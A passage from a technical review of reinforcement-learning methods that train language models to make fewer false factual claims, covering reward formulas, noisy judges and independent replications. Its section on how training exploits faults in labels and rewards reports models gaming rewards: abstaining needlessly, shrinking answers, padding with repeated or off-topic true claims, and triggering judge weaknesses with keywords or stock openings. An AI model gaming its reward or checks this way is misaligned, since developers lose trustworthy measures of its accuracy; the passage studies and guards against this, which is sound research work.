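The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in incorrect claims. The policy also learned to abstain, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward. On PopQA, a set of short questions about mostly obscure subjects, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the prompt required a guess, it was right about as often as before (20.6% against 20.2%), so training had not reduced its knowledge of the facts.

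GRPO beat DPO by a wide margin here, unlike in the experiments with Llama. The researchers attribute the gap to DPO's fixed preference pairs, in which the preferred answers still contain errors and stay the same while the policy changes. The two studies used different models and questions, so neither establishes how much precision a developer gains by labelling during training.

The comparison with the VeriScore reward is less clear than it appears in the table. The researchers describe that reward as VeriScore's output and don't mention the term that compares each answer with the starting model's, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to protect general quality. It is also not certain that judging the answer as a whole is what helps. The researchers tried a pass mark for VeriScore, but they set it at half the claims supported. They didn't try splitting an answer into claims and failing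 it for a single contradicted one, which would have isolated the effect of splitting.

*Only Say What You Know* reports a rerun of both rewards as baselines for a competing method, measured by VeriScore's $F_1$. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average over five benchmarks rose from 61.5% to 68.0% with the VeriScore reward and to 68.1% with the binary one. On the two smaller Qwen3 models, both rewards changed the average by less than a point. The two rewards differed by at most 0.7 points on each of the four models tested. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, but this rerun still gives reason not to choose between the two rewards based on the original figures.

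A reward of 0 or 1 also gives GRPO no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same score. Suppose each answer has 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of not being contradicted, and an answer passes only if none of its claims are contradicted. About 36% of answers pass, and about 81% of groups of four contain both passes and failures. If the chance per claim is 80%, only about 1% of answers pass, and 95% of the groups contain only failures. The binary reward therefore suits a policy that is already fairly accurate, or questions with short answers.

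An all-or-nothing reward is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a single wrongly flagged claim fails the whole answer. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims as contradicted, independently of one another, this reward would fail about a third of answers with 20 claims that were all correct. The same mistakes would lower a precision reward by about 0.02 per answer on average.

### Grouped claims and a gated penalty

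Dou and colleagues already trained their medical model with a reward, $R_{\text{task}}$, between 0 and 1, for how well an answer meets a list of clinical criteria. As scores on the common criteria levelled off, the model started to add rare clinical details, which increased the risk of false ones. The researchers added a penalty for false details and wanted it to be hard to dilute with repetition.

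Their program first groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one representative of each group. An answer that says the same true thing in five ways gets credit for it once. Grouping would also help with the overlapping claims about John Nash's degrees, where a single error could cost five claims. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{fact}}=-\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $b_k$ is 1 if the judge labels group $k$'s representative refuted or uncertain, and 0 if it is supported. The weight $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. This should give a central statement more weight than a passing detail, though a digression with a sentence to itself would also score high, because the weight ignores the question.

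The penalty then passes through a gate:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+g\,R_{\text{fact}},\qquad g=\sigma\!\left(\frac{10\,(R_{\text{task}}-0.85)}{0.2}\right)$$

The gate $g$ is under 0.01 when the task reward is 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and over 0.99 at 0.95. Answers with low task rewards therefore receive almost no penalty, so the policy can learn the medical content before it is penalised for errors of detail. A penalty from the start could teach it to write short, cautious answers.

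Under this design, a better task score can lower the total reward whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims are bad. For example, if a fifth of the weighted claims in each of two answers are bad, an answer with a task reward of 0.80 gets a total of about 0.78. A medically better answer, with a task reward of 0.90, gets only about 0.72 because nearly the full penalty applies to it. A gentler gate would avoid this.

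Baichuan compared the model with and without this part of the training. With it, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%, but the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, also fell, from 66.2 to 65.1. The evaluation used the same kind of pipeline as the training, but with a stronger extractor and live searches instead of stored verdicts. Dou and colleagues say that grouping also deals with the errors from stored verdicts, but it isn't obvious how. If a comparison by meaning confuses two doses in the store, it could also put them in the same group.

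### Rewards on single tokens

All these formulas give each answer a single number, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token in the answer. (Liu and Wang apply it only to the words of the claims, but true and false claims still share it.) In the three-answer example, training raises the probability of A's 18 supported claims and its two unsupported ones. It lowers the probability of all 50 claims in C, 30 of which are supported, and very slightly lowers that of B's five supported claims. Training on this group therefore discourages 35 supported claims and encourages only 18. Training on many groups should correct this, but slowly.

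*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents RLFH, which rewards claims separately and uses the policy itself as the judge. After writing an answer, the policy is prompted to split each sentence into claims and compare each claim with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It labels each claim correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong, using "vague" for claims that the passages can't settle. In a separate step, given the question and the whole answer, it rates how informative each claim is from 1 to 5.

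The reward for a claim's truthfulness is

$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\,f(\text{label})\,\lvert g(\text{rating})\rvert$$

where $f$ is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, $g$ converts the rating into a number, and $\alpha$ sets the overall weight. Suppose that $f$ is 1 or −1, $g$ is the rating itself and $\alpha$ is 1. Calling Yo-Yo Ma a flutist might then cost 5 and naming the wrong concert hall 1, whereas plain precision counts the two errors equally.

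Each sentence also gets a reward for informativeness, $\beta\log\big(\mu+\max(\epsilon,\sum_i g_i)\big)$, where the sum runs over its claims. The constants $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ set a floor, so that an empty sentence gets a fixed low score. The logarithm, as in the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, makes each further increase in the sum add less to the reward. Without the informativeness reward, the policy could avoid penalties by refusing to answer or writing very little.

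A program then finds where each claim was made in the answer. It looks for the longest sequence of characters that the claim and its sentence share in the same order, allowing gaps, and then locates the sentence in the answer. The truthfulness reward for each claim goes on the token where the claim ends. In "Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and plays the flute", the rewards would fall on or near "Paris", "1951" and "flute".

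The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and related to it, assigns the earlier tokens their share of the reward. PPO trains a second network to predict, at each point in the answer, how much reward is still to come. Suppose that after "plays the" the policy writes "cello" 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and "flute" 10% of the time, for a reward of −1. The prediction at that point should be 0.8. If nothing else follows, each word's advantage is its reward minus this prediction, which is −1.8 for "flute" and +0.2 for "cello". The correct birthplace earlier in the sentence keeps its own reward, but tokens before an error can still receive some of the penalty if they made the error more likely.

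Wen and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on two kinds of task that the training didn't include. The scores are FActScore precision, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge.

| Model | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 77.7% | 48.7% |
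| The same, FactTune with DPO | 65.2% | 77.8% | 50.6% |
| The same, RLFH | 71.4% | 78.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 81.3% | 46.7% |
| The same, RLFH | 65.1% | 83.0% | 52.3% |

After training, the Llama model made 6.2 correct claims per answer on HotpotQA, up from 4.6, and slightly fewer wrong ones. The gains on biographies are harder to interpret because both models declined to answer more often. Qwen answered 73% of those prompts before training and 59% after, and refusing the hardest ones would raise the average score of the remaining answers. The comparison with FactTune doesn't isolate the effect of token-level rewards, because RLFH, unlike FactTune, also labels new answers during training and weights claims by how informative they are.

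In principle, training with token-level credit should need fewer answers to get the same result, especially when answers are long and mix true and false claims. If an answer has 19 correct claims and one wrong one, the training signal can fall mainly on the error. Token-level credit should also reduce the model's incentive to drop a whole passage because of one wrong date.

However, this approach requires the program to match each claim to the right words, which is difficult when the extractor has rewritten "plays the flute" as "Ma is a flutist". PPO also needs its second network, and if that network predicts poorly, credit goes to the wrong tokens.

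Most importantly, each claim's label must be correct. When a judge wrongly rejects one of 20 true claims, a precision reward for the whole answer falls by about 0.05, and the advantages hardly change if the judge makes the same mistake in every answer of the group. A token-level reward, however, applies the full penalty to the true claim each time, so the policy learns to leave it out.

Using the policy as its own judge avoids the need for a separate judge model, but every update to the weights also changes the judge, which might become more lenient as training goes on. Retrieved passages reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. A frozen copy of the starting model, like the one that Goodfire's probes read, would keep the standard fixed but would require holding a second model in memory.

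## How training exploits faults in the labels and rewards

A policy in training drifts towards whatever earns a high reward, including answers that the developer would reject. Sometimes these answers score well because the judge labels a false claim "supported". In other cases every label is correct, but the reward formula gives a poor answer a high score. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make a similar distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, and note that a better judge fixes only the judge's own errors. Short answers, irrelevant claims and repetition come mainly from the formula, while needless abstention can come from either the judge or the formula.

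### Shorter answers

A policy trained on factual precision can increase its reward by saying less. When this happens, precision rises while the number of supported claims per answer falls.

Training on a factuality reward alone can shorten answers, but it doesn't always. Chen and colleagues report that it taught their model to write much shorter and less detailed answers, but their published comparison doesn't show this. When precision was the only reward, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, perhaps because the 1 in the reward's denominator creates a small bonus for detail.

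Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they rebuilt FAITH and asked the model for biographies. Its answers averaged 274 words before training and three words afterwards. The number of claims per answer fell from an average of 27.6 to 0.6, yet the FAITH model's biographies had the highest precision of any model's. On general instructions, its precision depended on how answers without claims were scored. It was 0.10 if they counted as zero and 0.78 if they were left out of the average.

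FAITH first trains the model on the short reference answers of quiz datasets. The biographies were already three words long after that stage, so reinforcement learning did not cause their brevity. The reward then did nothing to lengthen them, because the reward model learned from labels that count an answer as correct even if it is only part of the reference answer.

Developers have tried to keep models from shortening their answers by pairing answers of similar length or by rewarding detail, but rewarding detail can make answers less relevant. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for detail to the one for precision, precision rose from 69.7% to 74.5% and supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3 per answer. However, GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons, compared with 43.5% without the detail reward. The researchers found that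 the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

### True claims about something else

In one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, the question was "Who is Leon Wildes?". The model replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law, all of which a perfect judge would have accepted.

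A policy can usually make more correct claims about a general subject than about a little-known person, so changing the subject is an easy way to raise both precision and detail. Amatya and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they rebuilt the method. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model wrote twice that it had no information about him, and in between it explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The answer scored 0.93 for precision. An answer with ten claims about Suarez, four of them correct, would have scored $4/11$, or 0.36.

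Chen and colleagues' remedy is the reward term that compares each answer with the starting model's. In their main run, it raised the win rate above 50%. But the term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so the honest attempt to describe Suarez's life would still score no more than 0.46. The Suarez answer came from a run without this term. Amatya and colleagues then repeated the training with the term, and it made no measurable difference. Their runs had only about a tenth of the original number of steps, which may be too few for the term to matter.

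They also counted irrelevant claims, using a model to label each supported claim as relevant or not. Every method that gave long answers produced supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, while FAITH, which gave three-word answers, produced them in one. These counts don't show that training caused the problem, because the labeling model marked about 12% of the untrained model's supported biography claims as irrelevant, and about 11% after training with Chen and colleagues' reward. On general instructions, however, the share rose from 20% to 25%. The labeling model is also too strict. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels but 99% of its "relevant" ones.

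The policy still had an incentive to add irrelevant claims, because the reward rose with the number of them in an answer. A longer run would have given the policy more time to learn to add them.

### Repeated and trivial claims

Restating a safe fact adds one to both the number of supported claims and the total, which raises precision whenever it is below 1. An answer with six supported claims out of ten scores 0.60. If it adds five rewordings of one of the six, it scores $11/15$, or 0.73, without telling the reader anything new.

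Amatya and colleagues give an example from a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers. The judge rejected the most specific of the four claims they list, that she was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi. It accepted that she was a community leader, accepted the same claim with "an" in place of "a", and accepted that she was an activist. These three claims all count as supported, although together they contain at most two facts.

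A rise in the number of claims per hundred words may be a sign that training is exploiting faults in the labels or rewards. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Gemma model with FactAlign's method, the rate rose from 7.7 to 10.0, while the average answer shrank from 705 words to 593. Single answers yielded from 1 to 253 claims. The share of answers that used a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, so a search for repeated sentences would have been reassuring. Denser claims can also result from tighter writing, so someone has to read a few of the densest answers to determine the cause.

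Removing duplicate claims before scoring stops a model from earning credit for repetition, but it can still earn credit for distinct, trivial claims, such as that garden designers consider the climate. To prevent this, the reward needs some measure of how informative each claim is, like the rating in RLFH.

### Needless abstention

A policy gains by abstaining when a refusal earns more than an attempt does on average. KnowRL, which Amatya and colleagues also rebuilt, trains a model on short questions with a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy is right with probability $p$, an attempt earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, so refusing earns more when $p$ is below two thirds. In the first four training runs, the refusal rate rose to between 97% and 100%.

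In a fifth run, refusals stayed near 0.2%. This run began with supervised training on example answers, which in one test had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%, and it used much smaller updates than the released code specifies. Supervised training followed by the larger updates still ended in refusals. Refusing would still have raised the reward in the fifth run, where the average ended at −0.64, because a refusal would have earned at least 0 even with the full penalty for bad formatting. GRPO can reinforce only the answers it samples, and the policy probably refused too rarely for GRPO to reinforce refusing.

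A model's accuracy score can rise even as it gives fewer correct answers. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, the released KnowRL model refused 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but the score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the published measure counts only attempted questions.

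A judge that rejects too many correct answers can also teach a model to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on short questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The researchers compared a rule-based checker with a language model as judge, then varied the reward for abstaining.

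| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Rule-based checker | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Model as judge | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| The same, abstention earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| The same, abstention costs 0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |

(The shares of correct answers, and the abstention figures in the first two rows, follow from the published scores by subtraction.)

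Wei and colleagues do not measure why the rule-based checker had this effect, but the likely reason is that such checkers reject correct answers in unexpected wording. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time and the checker accepts 60% of its correct answers. An attempt then receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.42 and −1 with probability 0.58. The average is −0.16, so abstaining is better.

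The model judged by another model still abstained on 24% of questions. Much of this abstention seems justified, because the model abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention only on questions that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. This made the results slightly worse. They attribute the decline to the model's knowledge changing during training while the list of questions stayed the same.

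These experiments used short questions with reference answers, but a harsh judge should have the same effect on claims. Adding a claim raises the expected reward in Liu and Wang's setup only if the judge accepts it with a probability above 0.6. At the error rates worked out earlier for a precision of 0.35, VeriScore rejects 40% of true claims and accepts 2% of false ones. It would therefore accept a claim that is true with probability $p$ in $0.02+0.58p$ of cases, which never exceeds 0.6. No claim would then raise the expected reward, even one certain to be true. Liu and Wang's policy kept making claims, so the judge was presumably less harsh on their questions.

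### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

Two judges with the same error rate can have very different effects on training. Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if it is equally likely for every correct answer, or equally likely for every wrong one. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce that property, but nothing it writes makes a random error more or less likely.

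Random errors mostly weaken the signal. Let $a$ be the rate of false acceptance and $b$ the rate of false rejection. Applied to claims, the formula that Gupta and Joshi use gives an answer with a true precision of $P$ an expected score of

$$a(1-P)+(1-b)P=a+JP,\qquad J=1-a-b$$

With the rates for VeriScore just given, $J$ is 0.58, so a true gap of 0.10 between two answers shrinks to 0.058 on average. GRPO removes the constant $a$ when it subtracts the group's mean. In theory, training moves in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive, makes no progress at $J=0$, and moves in the wrong direction when $J$ is negative. This rule is only approximate, since in experiments with code, false acceptances harmed training more than false rejections did at the same $J$.

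False acceptances that a policy can trigger are far more dangerous. In a 2026 experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues planted such faults in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. The policy learned to solve 85.6% of the tasks with a sound checker, but only 0.6% when the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the keyword "python". When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", progress stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

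Judges that nobody has tampered with have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Five of ten mathematics runs with another judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

### Why studies of noisy labels disagree

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect checker is good enough. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics and reversed the checker's verdicts for 40% of the questions. The model reached 72.0% on the test set MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all verdicts were correct. In 2026, Plesner and colleagues trained on code and reversed up to 15% of the verdicts, each time for a whole group of answers. Their best result was within 2 points of the result without errors.

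Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used GRPO to train a Qwen model specialised in mathematics on 12,769 problems, all with wrong reference answers. On MATH-500, it scored 9.0 points lower than the same model trained on clean data and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. When half the reference answers were wrong, five modified training algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO, so they recovered none of the loss.

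The main difference is that the wrong reference answers were mistakes the starting model had made, whereas reversed verdicts are unrelated to the answers the model already tends to give. Training with the wrong reference answers therefore rewarded the model every time for mistakes it was already inclined to make, and the average reward was 149% higher than on clean data.

Zhu and Kang also made sure that the answers they used as wrong labels were actually incorrect. An earlier study had reported that training only on wrong labels lowered the MATH-500 score by less than 5%, but when Zhu and Kang rechecked its data, they found that at least 16% of those labels were correct.

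The studies also differ in the amount of error, which makes their disagreement look larger than it is. With half of the reference answers wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of a little over 3 points on MATH-500, close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues found at 40% error. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but neither result supports ignoring errors in the labels. Natural errors can also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, and five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

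Persistent false acceptances don't always do harm, however. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen model to write short Python programs and rewarded it for passing either about three tests per task or about 105. With the weaker tests, the average reward was 8.4 points higher, and about half of the falsely rewarded programs were genuinely wrong. Yet accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share didn't grow over 400 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Two other small models gave similar results. All three had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might still learn to exploit such gaps.

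### What carries over to factual claims

Most of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi cover concern mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Their survey describes no experiment that deliberately added errors to claim-by-claim labels for prose. Tolerance for random errors also seems to depend on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, which many factuality studies use, collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

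The distinction between random and triggerable errors should still apply, because it depends on how the policy learns and not on the subject. Errors are close to random when a judge gives different verdicts on the same claim from one run to the next. False rejections of facts that search results don't cover are systematic, and a policy can learn to avoid them by keeping to well-documented facts. Its answers would then be blander, but not false. Errors in which the judge accepts bare song titles or vaguely worded statements are more worrying, because a policy can easily produce more of both.

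Zhu and Kang's result applies most directly to labels from a model's own knowledge, which can also reward mistakes the model already tends to make. Tian and colleagues still reduced errors with such labels, so the damage need not outweigh the benefit. No one in these studies measured how much this damage reduces the benefit.

### When the judge falls behind the policy

As the policy improves, its remaining errors can become harder to detect, so error rates measured before training may no longer hold. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, though this comparison involved no training. A medical experiment did involve training, with a judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from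 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Retraining the judge on tricks the policy has found helps for a while. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances, but a fresh search found new strings that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a perfectly reliable one. Using the reliable checker at every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, which no developer could afford with human fact-checkers.

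### Checks during training

The average reward can rise during all of these failures, so a developer has to measure other things. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a numerical condition under which reward rises while correctness falls. Suppose the share of answers the judge accepts rises from 60% to 70%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has gone up, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 54% to 49%.

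They also prove that the training record alone can't expose this. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The judge gives identical verdicts in both, and the policy receives identical updates. The two records have the same statistical properties, so any alarm based on them would go off equally often. Only outside information about correctness, such as human labels, can distinguish the cases. The proof assumes that the judge stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer.

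A developer can set aside a few hundred questions and have each saved version of the policy answer them. For each version, it helps to record the words, claims and supported claims per answer, and the claims per hundred words. It also helps to record the spread of these measures, because averages can hide a split between very short and very long answers. Answers with no claims need a separate count, because how they are included in the average can change precision as much as it did for FAITH.

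To interpret the abstention rate, a developer needs to know which questions the policy declines. Sampling several answers to each question before training shows which questions the starting model can usually answer, and abstaining on those is needless. Any report of accuracy on attempted questions should also give the share of all questions answered correctly. That share would have made the problem with the released KnowRL model obvious immediately.

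To check relevance, a model can label each supported claim as relevant or irrelevant, or compare each answer with the starting model's answer. Such labels can overstate irrelevance, so a change in measured irrelevance during training is more informative than its level. Reading the twenty answers with the most claims labeled irrelevant would probably have been enough to catch the Leon Wildes case.

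The judge for these evaluations should differ from the one that supplies the reward. Chen and colleagues used a small Llama model to compare answers during training and GPT-4o afterwards. Wei and colleagues graded their final model with judges from three developers, and its score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, ranged only from 35.6% to 39.7%. For claims, it also helps to use a different evidence source, because two models that read the same search snippets will miss many of the same facts.

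People should also periodically label a sample of claims from the current policy. They should check acceptances at least as closely as rejections, because a policy can learn to produce claims that are wrongly accepted. In the audit of VeriScore, 3% of acceptances were wrong, so a sample of 100 acceptances should contain about three errors. If a later sample contains ten, the developer should stop the run, find out what the new errors have in common, and resume from a version saved before they appeared.

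## Whether the trained models are more factual

The people who invent a training method usually also measure its gains. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the GRPO method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They first followed each method's original procedure as closely as they could, then used each one to train Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results on the same questions. Only FLAME, FactAlign and the GRPO method label claims in long answers. KnowRL and FAITH learn from short questions with reference answers, so their results are less relevant to claim-by-claim labels.

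### Each method in its own setting

| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, lead over ordinary preference training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released model | Change in $F_1$ | +7.3 points | +2.7 points |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in $F_1$ | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
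| GRPO method | Biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| GRPO method | Alpaca Fact precision | 60.2% to 79.7% | 61.9% to 64.7% |
| FAITH, without its final retrieval step | Precision on questions the model should know | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

No method's results were reproduced in full. The KnowRL row shows a higher score, but the released model got it by refusing 93% of the questions.

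The best result for claim labels comes from FactAlign's released model. On 190 LongFact questions, its answers averaged 12.0 unsupported claims and 32.4 supported ones, compared with 14.7 and 30.5 for the Llama model it started from. Precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%. The gain in $F_1$ has a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.2 points, and it was about as large when the checker searched Wikipedia instead of the web. People other than the model's developers ran this evaluation, which makes it a stronger test than most published gains have had.

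Retraining FactAlign from scratch failed. Amatya and colleagues used a small Gemma model and left out the general preference data that the recipe mixes with the factuality labels, and $F_1$ fell from 42.8% to 40.1%. The original paper's own run without that data also fell slightly, from 61.7% to 61.3%. The two results agree, and they suggest that most of the published rise in $F_1$ for Gemma needs the general data, which makes answers longer. (The levels differ by about 19 points because the rebuilt test used a LongFact version regenerated in 2026. Only changes within one evaluation are comparable.)

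To reproduce FLAME, Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 in all four published variants. They count the factuality claim as reproduced because FLAME's biographies reached a precision of 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. That seems generous, since the model with ordinary preference training also scored higher than in the original paper (51.6% against 42.3%), which cut FLAME's lead by more than half. A model fine-tuned on human answers, with no preference training, scored 53.9%, so in this rerun FLAME mostly avoided the loss of precision that ordinary preference training causes. On FAVA, FLAME had no lead (50.9% against 51.5%).

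When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FAITH, their model improved on two of four question sets. It never learned to refuse questions, although the method's estimator classed between 17% and 56% of them as unknown to the model. The published method gains about 10 points in total, mostly from a final step that corrects answers with retrieved text. Amatya and colleagues could not run that step because they lacked its training data at the time.

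The GRPO method fell furthest short of its published gain. The rebuilt run had 400 training steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and it trained only an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 over the run, with single batches varying by as much as 0.9. Amatya and colleagues had predicted before the evaluation that the gain would be far below the published one. They say the run used a tenth of the original budget and so does not test the method itself.

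### Five methods on one model

To compare the methods, Amatya and colleagues trained adapters on Llama 3.1 8B for each one. They used VeriScore to check the long answers and GPT-4o to grade the short ones. The table gives precision and the number of supported claims per answer for the long answers, and the shares of correct and declined answers for the short ones.

| Model | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | SimpleQA: correct / declined | TruthfulQA: correct / declined |
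|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% / 12.0 | 61.8% / 19.9 | 3.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% / 10.8% |
| FLAME | 33.8% / 10.6 | 62.1% / 18.2 | 3.2% / 85.1% | 42.4% / 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% / 11.7 | 59.8% / 18.1 | 3.2% / 81.3% | 43.5% / 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% / 11.3 | 58.2% / 20.8 | 3.2% / 82.2% | 40.3% / 12.4% |
| GRPO method | 34.2% / 10.1 | 62.4% / 17.6 | 5.2% / 41.4% | 23.1% / 36.8% |
| FAITH | 37.4% / 0.4 | 10.1% / 0.1 | 4.9% / 0.0% | 17.0% / 2.9% |

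The trained models that write full answers differ in precision from the untrained model by less than the margin of error in nearly all cases. The exception is KnowRL, whose biographies have significantly lower precision. FAITH has the highest precision on biographies only because its answers are a few words long.

After a model had removed irrelevant claims, the GRPO method's $F_1$ on biographies was significantly higher than the untrained model's (0.342 against 0.325). The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the number of supported claims needed for full marks for detail from 20 to 23. The GRPO method also had significantly higher precision than the untrained model when they checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles, but not when they used search results.

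After training, the models declined fewer short questions and got more of them wrong, a change that the results on long questions don't show. On SimpleQA, the untrained model declined four in five questions and got 15% wrong. The GRPO method's model declined two in five and got 53% wrong, while its share of correct answers rose by 1.8 points. FAITH's model declined none and got 95% wrong. Judged only by the share of correct answers, both trained models would have looked like improvements.

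Most of these changes came before training used the factuality reward or preference pairs. Every method except FactAlign starts with supervised fine-tuning, and Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after that stage. On the short questions, the second stage changed the share of correct answers by at most 0.7 percentage points. For the GRPO method, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.6% during the supervised stage. The second stage then corrected 38 wrong TruthfulQA answers and made 42 correct ones wrong.

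### How far the null result reaches

The comparison had enough questions to detect a large effect. A difference of 0.017 in $F_1$ was statistically significant, so a gain of 20 points in precision, like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report for biographies, would almost certainly have been significant too. It is unclear, however, whether the training took effect.

Training mostly did not raise a method's own reward. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. The untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's on FLAME's reward and were indistinguishable from KnowRL's on KnowRL's reward. FactAlign's model scored slightly but clearly better on its own reward. The GRPO method's model also scored better on its own reward, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check. If a model had learned to earn more reward without becoming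 more factual, that would count heavily against the reward, but these runs provide little evidence about what happens when a model does learn to earn a factuality reward.

The training was small. All the runs for the common comparison took about 140 GPU hours together, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 40 H100 processors for the policy alone in a single run. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they can't estimate how much results vary between runs. FLAME was also at a disadvantage because its fact-seeking training examples came from Llama-2 70B. Its central idea is that the policy should learn from its own answers, which the comparison did not test on Llama 3.1.

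The missing 3,300 steps of reinforcement learning can't explain the whole difference, because the results already differed after supervised fine-tuning. In the original GRPO experiments, fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples raised biography precision by 10.6 points and Alpaca Fact precision by 9.9. Amatya and colleagues had the same released examples, but after this stage precision had changed by only 0.2 points on each test. Their fine-tuning may not have fully worked, since the finished model used the required format in only 60% of its Alpaca Fact answers. The checkers may also have differed. The same untrained Llama model scores 25.9% on biographies in the original paper and 35.1% in the common comparison, so a weakness that training corrected under one checker may have lowered the score less under the other.

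The study is evidence against the expectation that a developer can cheaply apply a published recipe to another model and get most of the published gain. It also weakens the claims that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness and that KnowRL's SimpleQA score reflects better answers. It has no bearing on FactTune, Mask-DPO, RLFH or the binary reward, which were not among the five methods tested.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about the differences between the papers and the released code. By publication, only FAITH's developers had replied. They supplied the training data for the missing retrieval step and confirmed that they had lost the settings for the Llama version.

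### A comparison by competitors

In *Only Say What You Know*, researchers from Peking University and Microsoft tested two of the rewards again, as baselines for their own method. They trained five models with the VeriScore reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and with the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. The table splits their VeriScore results into precision and recall (detail relative to a fixed target), averaged over five sets of questions.

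| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | The rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
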